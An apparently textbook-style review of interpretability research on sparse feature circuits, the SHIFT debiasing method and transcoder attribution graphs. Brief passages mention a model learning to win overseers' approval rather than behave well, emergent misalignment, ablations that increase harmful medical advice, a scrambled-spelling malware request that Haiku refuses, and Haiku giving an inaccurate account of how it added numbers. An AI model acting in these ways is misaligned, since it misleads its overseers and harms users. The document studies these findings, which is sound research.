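Two studies from late 2026 examined the same behaviour with different units, so they are a useful check on the original circuit. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, also used Pythia-70M but trained their own TopK autoencoders, with 32 latents per activation dimension instead of 64. They trained separate autoencoders for each attention head's queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine where the head attends and what it copies.

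Solinsky and Pakhomov found latents for plural nouns, for plural main subjects and for producing a plural verb. Removing these latents from the subject in a prompt such as "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding singular latents had less effect. They conclude that the model mainly marks plurals and treats singular as the default, which linguists call a privative representation. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Pythia-70M also had latents that were active on plural nouns but had no effect on the verb, so labeling a latent "plural nouns" does not show that it is part of the circuit.

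Marks and colleagues could easily miss this asymmetry, because their method averages a latent's effects over pairs in both directions. Their diagram shows which latents matter for the choice, but not whether the model represents singular and plural in equivalent ways.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied neurons instead of autoencoders and followed the circuit through training. They used Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting weights. Their sentences had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". They ranked MLP neurons with relevance patching and tested the top ones by intervening on them.

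They measure sufficiency instead of faithfulness because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit when testing a single component. They run the model on "The key to the cabinet" but give the chosen neurons the values they have for "The keys to the cabinet". If this moves the prediction as far as changing the word would, sufficiency is 1. Suppose the log probability of "is" minus that of "are" is 3.5 for the first sentence and −3.5 for the second. If the swap lowers this difference from 3.5 to 0, sufficiency is 3.5/7 = 0.5. The rest of the model starts from an ordinary sentence, so this test should create fewer unfamiliar activations than ablating everything outside the circuit. Their second measure, necessity, is similar to completeness and gives the share of the preference that disappears when the neurons are set to their average values.

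The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training. Before that, they always preferred singular verbs, which fits the idea that singular is the default but could also reflect how common the verbs are. Pythia-1B chose the correct verb for both sentences in 99% of pairs after 2,000 steps and in 95% when training ended at 143,000. Its circuit kept changing while its behaviour stayed almost the same. Two attention heads controlled agreement early in training, but a different head controlled it by the end. The number of neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures also tended to fall.

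By the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1B. Yao and colleagues found this circuit on one template, but it also worked on simple sentences, relative clauses and real sentences from Wikipedia. These results are stronger evidence that the circuit generalizes than a test on new nouns in the same template would be. The attention heads involved changed during training, so a circuit found in one version of a model may not describe a later version, even if both give the same answers.

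All three studies support the same basic account, in which the model detects number at the subject, carries it forward and uses it to choose the verb form. Marks and colleagues found this with latents from L1-trained autoencoders, Solinsky and Pakhomov with TopK latents, and Yao and colleagues with neurons, so the account probably does not depend on one kind of unit. The individual nodes are less certain, since the studies divide the same behaviour into different parts. The two later studies also describe the unequal roles of singular and plural and the changes in the circuit during training, which the 86-node diagram does not show.

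## Editing a model through its circuit and finding circuits automatically

Marks and colleagues used circuits to describe how a language model handles subject-verb agreement correctly, and also to fix a classifier that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reason. Their procedure, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), finds the latents that the classifier relies on and turns off those that a person judges irrelevant to the task.

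### The steps of SHIFT

A classifier meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays might learn to recognise the hospital instead, if the images of sick and healthy patients came from different hospitals. Most remedies for such unintended cues need some labelled examples in which the cue and the correct answer disagree, such as healthy patients from the first hospital. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has such examples. It starts with a classifier built on a language model and has four steps:

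1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers on its training data, with m = −log P(correct label).
2. Have a person inspect each latent in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still at zero.

The training texts are not paired with contrasting texts, so the first step uses the zero-ablation version of the circuit search. The edges may help a person understand a latent, but the edit in the third step uses only the circuit's nodes.

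### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier applied logistic regression to Pythia-70M's activations at the end of the second-to-last layer, averaged over all tokens in a biography. The language model stayed fixed, even during the optional retraining.

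The circuit had 67 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". The 12 they kept included one for nursing words such as "RN". They judged each latent by reading passages from a general text collection and checking which tokens it promoted, without using more labelled biographies. Raters found the circuit's latents easier to interpret than the agreement latents, giving the top 30 an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 62.3.

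The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, in per cent:

| Method | Profession | Worst group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

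"Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. In concept bottleneck probing, a person picks 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activation and each word's activation. The skylines ablate the 55 latents or neurons that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set, which requires labels that SHIFT does not have. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data.

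Gender accuracy scores the same predictions as if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". Call male professors and female nurses the familiar groups, because the training set contained them, and the other two the unfamiliar groups. Since all four groups are the same size,

gender accuracy = 50% + (accuracy on familiar groups − accuracy on unfamiliar groups)/2

A classifier that ignores gender should do equally well on the familiar and unfamiliar groups, which gives a gender accuracy of 50%. Profession accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the familiar and unfamiliar groups, so we can calculate both from the table. The original classifier was right on 99.3% of the familiar groups and 24.5% of the unfamiliar ones. After SHIFT, it was right on 92.5% and 84.5%. Random guessing also gives a gender accuracy of 50%, so a good classifier needs high profession accuracy as well.

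Retraining raised profession accuracy to the oracle's level, although gender still predicted every label in the training data. This happened because the classifier had to rely more on job information with most of the gender latents turned off. Its worst-group accuracy remained about three points below the oracle's.

SHIFT without retraining matched the accuracy of the feature skyline, which selects features using labels, on profession and beat it by 13 percentage points on the worst group. Human judgement therefore worked at least as well as selection by labels. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Ablating neurons chosen using labels still left the classifier heavily dependent on gender.

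### Whether the circuit was necessary

The preprint tested SHIFT on one small model, one dataset and one pair of professions. Gender is also an easy cue to recognise, because individual words such as "she" reveal it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and varied which autoencoders supplied the latents:

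| Autoencoders | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| ReLU, embeddings and layers 0 to 4 | 88% |
| ReLU, embeddings only | 86% |
| ReLU, layers 0 to 4 only | 84% |
| TopK, residual stream of layer 4 only | 90% |

The embedding autoencoder processes each token before the model combines it with other tokens, so its latents can only reflect which token is present. Turning off its latents for "she" and "he" is therefore much like deleting those words from the biographies, which requires no interpretability method. The TopK result also shows that a single autoencoder, at the layer that feeds the classifier, was enough. The experiment is good evidence that latents can separate gender from profession, but weak evidence that tracing a computation through several layers helps to correct a classifier.

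A subtler cue would be a harder test of SHIFT. Marks and colleagues were partly motivated by the worry that a model trained on human feedback could learn to win its overseers' approval instead of behaving well, because both explain the training rewards equally well. To apply SHIFT in that case, a person would have to distinguish latents for good answers from latents for answers that look good, using little more than example passages.

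### Results on larger models

Yin and colleagues applied SHIFT to Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared it with CircuitLasso, their regression method, and with sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a small number of latents. Each cell gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
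| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |

The SHIFT figures for Pythia are identical to the original ones, so the new evidence comes from Gemma. Without retraining, SHIFT did poorly on Gemma. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered gender accuracy to 51.6%, close to the ideal, but raised profession accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%. Retraining the classifier fixed this, so the activations must still have contained the profession information, which the old classifier was using badly. Retraining, the fourth step of SHIFT, is optional on Pythia but essential on the Gemma models.

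SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods also shrank. With retraining, SHIFT beat concept bottleneck probing in profession accuracy by 10 points on Pythia, 4 on Gemma 2 2B and 1 on Gemma 2 9B, though SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower on Gemma 2 9B.

CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT without building a circuit across layers. For this task, Yin and colleagues ranked the latents of one layer by their regression coefficients for predicting the label, then picked out the gender latents by hand. The computation took 107 seconds on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the manual step, in which a person read 59 latents for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT. That step may well have taken longer than either computation.

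### Replacing the person

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, it read five strongly activating passages and the five tokens the latent promoted most, then rated how closely the latent related to each concept. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This agreement is only moderate, even though they had adjusted the instructions after looking at disagreements.

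They wanted to compare autoencoders, so they turned the result of the edit into a score:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

In the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders scored higher than ReLU ones, with the best results at an L0 between 20 and 100.

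Scores with and without the language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81, so a faster variant drops the ratings and ablates the latents that contribute most to a separate classifier for the unwanted cue. This variant needs labels for the cue, which SHIFT was designed to avoid needing. It measures how well an autoencoder concentrates gender in a few latents, but no longer tests whether anyone could find those latents by inspecting them.

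Karvonen and colleagues included the score in SAEBench under the name "spurious correlation removal", and *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses it to compare training methods. Chanin's audit showed that the score can rank a perfect autoencoder below flawed ones, so a small improvement in the score is weak evidence of a better autoencoder.

The benchmark also showed that the same biased data can produce classifiers with different biases. On Gemma 2 2B, the classifier for professors and nurses relied mainly on profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. Profession accuracy had little room to improve, so Karvonen and colleagues had to reverse the task and ablate profession latents to improve gender accuracy. Yin and colleagues' classifier for the same language model relied more on gender. Training details may explain the difference, since Karvonen and colleagues found that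 batch size alone affected how much a classifier used each cue.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) kept the original task but used autoencoders specialised in rare concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining, and profession accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2%. These autoencoders also accounted for some of what the circuit had assigned to error nodes. But the paper chose the latents to ablate automatically, using labels from the balanced set, so part of the gain may come from better information about which latents to remove.

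### Erasing a concept directly

A researcher who has labels for the unwanted concept can remove it without an autoencoder. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that edits activations so that their average is the same for both genders, which prevents any linear classifier from predicting gender better than chance. Applied to BERT's representations of biographies from the same dataset, the method removed all linearly readable information about gender. The gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession correlated with the share of women in that profession, and the edit reduced this correlation from 0.87 to 0.39.

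This method would fail on SHIFT's training set, where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Giving men and women the same average activation would also give professors and nurses the same average activation, so no linear classifier could tell the professions apart. A researcher would need other texts with gender labels in which gender and profession do not coincide. Such texts are easy to find for gender but may not exist for a cue nobody has anticipated. SHIFT's main advantage is that a person can discover such a cue while reading the circuit, but an experiment about gender hardly tests this.

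A later method applies the same idea during fine-tuning. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) removes the directions of unwanted concepts from a language model's activations, so that the model cannot learn to rely on them. One of its three tasks was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts giving harmful answers to general questions. The method reduced such answers tenfold without changing the training data or harming performance on it. An earlier version, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, ablated latents of sparse autoencoders, and models learned the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases. These tasks go beyond a linear classifier on a fixed model, so they are better evidence than the biographies that the approach could be useful.

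### Circuits for thousands of behaviours

People chose which behaviour to study in all these experiments, but Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours automatically in ordinary text. It first collects contexts in which Pythia-70M gives the correct next token a probability of at least 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment. It leaves out contexts where the same pair of tokens appeared earlier, because the model could simply be repeating the pair.

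The pipeline then groups the contexts by what happens inside the model, using a method adapted from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). Marks and colleagues tried several descriptions of each context, including activations, latent values, indirect effects and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. The gradient shows which changes to the weights would improve a prediction. If two contexts have similar gradients, the same changes would improve both predictions, which suggests that the model handles the contexts similarly. The gradient-based clustering covered 100,000 contexts.

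Finally, the pipeline treats each cluster as a dataset and searches for its circuit, using m = −log P(next token) as the metric and zero ablation. Marks and colleagues published the resulting circuits for thousands of clusters online, mostly without labels.

Two of the hand-labelled circuits suggest that a cluster that appears to show one behaviour can involve two mechanisms. In one cluster, the model continues numbered sequences, for example by predicting "4" after "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Some latents in the attention output of layer 3 respond to many numbers and letters and promote the next one in the sequence. Other, much narrower latents detect that the text before the missing number also came before "3", and carry information about the "3" forward. Both kinds feed into a layer 5 latent that turns "3" into "4" in such lists.

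In the other cluster, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One latent promotes "to" after words that can come directly before it, as in "They were excited to". Another is active on the object of a verb or preposition, as in "They asked us to". Both paths affect the output in layer 5 but remain partly separate. Someone reading only the texts might have described the whole cluster as "predicts 'to'".

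Autoencoders can split one feature into several latents, so the two latents may belong to the same mechanism. One could test whether the mechanisms are separate by ablating the first latent and checking that the model's performance drops on "They were excited to" but not on "They asked us to".

Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an important open problem. They reported no faithfulness or completeness scores for the cluster circuits and did not measure how many clusters correspond to a real behaviour. The pipeline also considers only contexts where the model's prediction is correct and confident, so it cannot explain the model's mistakes.

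### Describing circuits automatically

Thousands of unlabelled circuits are of little use if a person has to interpret every node. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this interpretation. It uses relevance patching to find the important MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the system could also describe latents.

Labels usually come from the passages on which a unit is most active, which can hide the influence of words much earlier in the text. ADAG instead gives each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. For a neuron with value a, they are

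input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = a × ∂logitⱼ/∂a

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The first list estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's value, and the second how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

ADAG then groups neurons with similar lists. If two neurons have a cosine similarity of s for their inputs and t for their outputs, their combined similarity is 2st/(s + t), with negative values counted as zero. For s = 0.9 and t = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but affect the output differently therefore tend to end up in separate groups. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

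Language models then describe each group and score each description by how well it predicts the numbers in the lists, much as they do for latents. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for a circuit that answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The average correlations for input attributions were 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For output contributions they were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison favours the language model because it submitted the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

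Interventions supported some of the labels. The model normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues turned off a group labelled "capital city first token", the answer became "Texas", as if the model had found the state but not its capital. Turning off most other groups had little effect.

They also studied a prompt that can lead the model to give dangerous medical advice, in which a hurried user has five pills left and has forgotten which to take next. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Turning off 13 neurons in a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest, although a fifth of the answers also became incoherent. But turning off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful advice to zero, and turning off one labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it to 56%. Both effects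 are the opposite of what the labels suggest, so anyone editing a model using automatic labels has to test each edit.

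## Circuits from transcoders: attribution graphs

The autoencoders in a sparse feature circuit give latents for the vectors that enter and leave each MLP layer, but they don't show how the MLP computes the output vectors from the input vectors. Gradients link the input latents to the output latents on a particular text, but these links may not hold on other texts.

The strength of a link between two latents through an MLP can depend on the values of other latents. Suppose two latents with values p and q feed one MLP neuron, and a later latent takes the neuron's value, ReLU(p + q − 3). When p and q are both 2, a small rise in p raises the later latent by the same amount, so the link from p has a strength of 1. If q is 0 and p is still 2, the neuron is off and the link has a strength of 0. In a real MLP, a latent typically acts through many neurons at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024),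 in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one text. One text isn't enough to tell whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes fails to. Averaging over many texts gives a general link, but doesn't show how much the link mattered in any one of them.

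### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network with few active units that imitates what the MLP does. Its encoder and decoder work like those of a ReLU autoencoder, but the training target is different:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The input x is what the MLP receives, and the transcoder's output ŷ has to match the MLP's output instead of x.

The residual stream is a sum, and a later transcoder's encoder takes dot products with it, so the pre-activation of a later latent j splits into separate contributions. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, latent i in an earlier transcoder contributes directly

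zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is latent i's decoder direction and eⱼ is latent j's row of the encoder. If the dot product is 0.5, latent i adds 1.5 when its value is 3 and 0.5 when its value is 1. The value changes from text to text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. If an attention head carries the information from another token, the contribution also includes the head's attention weight, which does depend on the text.

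The same calculation can identify what a latent responds to without any example passages. The dot product of eⱼ with each token embedding in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate the latent most directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also combined sparsity with accurate predictions at least as well as autoencoders did.

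### Writing to several layers at once

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a graph can contain long chains of latents that all mean the same thing. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven Copenhagen latents in a row. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten such chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer l is

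ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

where zₘ contains the latents that read at layer m. In this architecture a single Copenhagen latent can do the work of the whole chain. On a similar prompt, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

The extra decoders make training computationally demanding. A model with 36 layers needs 36 × 37/2 = 666 decoder matrices instead of 36. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU latents, but TopK also works. For each token, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the 360 with the largest effect on the output. In Qwen3-8B-Base, most of the middle layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct, got 12 to 14 latents each, while the last layer averaged fewer than one. This left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% when every layer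 had exactly ten latents. A JumpReLU version left 32.2% unexplained with 452 active latents, and 41% of the latents in its dictionary were dead.

### Building the graph for one prompt

A replacement model uses the cross-layer transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, they report only the reconstruction error, which was 21.7% with 30 million latents, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

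An explanation of a model that disagrees with the original half the time would be of little use, so they build a more exact version for each prompt, the local replacement model. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides.
2. Compute the latents from the recorded activations, and subtract the transcoder's output from each real MLP output to get an error term.
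3. Treat the attention patterns, the divisors and the error terms as constants, and calculate how much each node contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.
5. Label the remaining latents and combine those with similar roles into groups, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes.
6. Change some of the groups in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

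The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The third step works because the only nonlinear operation left is each latent's activation function. The contributions to a latent therefore add up exactly to its pre-activation, and one backward pass from the latent computes them all. Each edge is the earlier node's value multiplied by a weight. This resembles the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, but the weight includes every route through the frozen attention heads.

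Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same node. Suppose that the token "Austin" receives 3 from a "say Austin" latent, 1 from a Texas latent and −1 from an error term. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the "say Austin" latent gets half its input from the Texas latent and half from another error term, the Texas latent's total influence on the answer is

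0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix A, the influences along paths of every length are

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

With the default setting, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* runs the calculations and interventions for other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it and limits each graph to 7,500 latents because larger graphs use too much memory.

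The influences also measure how much of a graph is unexplained. If the Texas latent in the example gets all its input from the token "Dallas", half of the influence on "Austin" begins at a token and half at error terms. The graph's replacement score, the share that begins at tokens, is then 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues also report a completeness score, which gives partial credit to nodes with some input from error terms. Unlike the completeness of a sparse feature circuit, it is best at 1. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for separate transcoders.

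### Three findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and they describe only a small part of what the model does on each prompt.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, which combine with latents for naming a capital to activate "say Austin" latents. Direct edges also connect Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by setting groups of latents to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but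 left the group for naming a capital nearly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step. Later work using neurons also found this step.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. The intervention worked only at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding latents for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found latents for planned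 words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacks them or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

The arithmetic example is 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, at about 92, while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the size estimate. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 instead gave 91, which fits this pattern less well because 6 + 6 would end in 2.

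The intermediate "6 plus 9" latents are necessary because a latent applies its nonlinearity to a sum of inputs. If a latent adds one term for the first number and one for the second, its pre-activations satisfy

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect a sum of 5 in a single step. Haiku's latent for "6 plus 9" was also active in astronomical tables and journal citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the latent with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which does not match the attribution graph.

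### Where the graph and the model can part

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms make up every difference, so the matching output is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compared them by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. The graphs therefore show fairly well which latents matter, but they are a poor guide to the exact size of a distant effect.

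A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders revealed Copenhagen and Denmark latents that strengthened each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer version did not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studied the problem in a small model with a known algorithm. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The usual sparsity penalties favoured this because one latent that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than several latents that each write to one. The short paths that make these graphs readable may therefore sometimes be artefacts.

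Error terms cause a more visible gap. As in sparse feature circuits, nobody can label them. In an attribution graph they also have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, latents for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and latents for well-known people suppress them. Explaining an invented answer therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents were off. Researchers can add these latents to the graph by hand if they already suspect they are involved, or compare the prompt with one about an unknown person.

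### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then leaves out why a head attended to one token and not another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", which explains very little. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

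Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this gap. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by combining a query from the token that is looking for information with a key from the token that may provide it. Both are linear functions of the residual stream, so if latents describe the stream at each token, the score splits into one term for each pair of latents, plus terms for biases and errors:

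score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ′)

Here z and d belong to the latents at the query token, z′ and d′ belong to those at the key token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. In the multiple-choice example, latents for needing to choose an option interacted with "correct answer" latents on the option 1945. Moving the "correct answer" latents to another option changed Haiku's answer. In the other example, removing the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

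To identify which heads carried an edge, Kamath and colleagues have to keep routes from passing through several attention layers. A route can use any head in a layer or skip the layer, so five layers of eight heads already allow 9⁵ = 59,049 routes. They therefore went back to autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer. As a result, the links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the given prompt. Sparse replacements for the attention layers would avoid this problem, but they accumulated larger errors. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look directly for readable low-dimensional parts of the queries and keys.

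In a preliminary experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is close to chance, so the model did not systematically pick the wrong option. "Correct answer" latents were still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model usually still recognised the right answer.

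Goel and colleagues traced the failure to the attention heads that normally fetch the right option. They used latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. A latent for refusing and offering something safer was active at the query token and interacted negatively with latents for harmful content at the key token, which lowered the attention score. Suppressing that single refusal latent raised accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result. An ordinary attribution graph would have missed this interaction because it treats attention as fixed. The account is incomplete, since suppressing the harm latent on the right option did not reliably restore the answer.

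### Strong links that do nothing

Transcoders first appealed to researchers because the strength of a link between two latents is the same for every text. If researchers could interpret these strengths, they could draw one circuit diagram for the whole model instead of a graph for each prompt. But the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are latents, so even latents with no functional connection have links. With the three colours in a plane, for example, a latent that writes along red and a later one that reads along green have a link of −1/2, even if that link serves no function in the model. Researchers call such links interference weights. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), researchers studied single prompts mainly to avoid them.

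In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to rewrite the model as about 331 million direct links between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect of this link can only make predictions worse.

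They gave each link two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the link would change the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is the average rise in prediction loss when the link is removed. Link strength predicted neither score well, although the strongest links of some latents were useful. Removing the 70% of links with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective links were nearly all helpful.

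This does not yield a readable diagram, because tens of millions of helpful links remain. In a random sample, 48% of links had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better filter. Measuring helpfulness also takes too much computation in large models. Ameisen and colleagues use a correction that takes less computation. It multiplies each link by a measure of how often the two latents are active together, but this discards links through which one latent reliably keeps another inactive.

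### Compared with sparse feature circuits

| | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Autoencoder latents and error terms for the residual stream, attention and MLPs | Transcoder latents in place of the MLPs, plus error terms, tokens and outputs |
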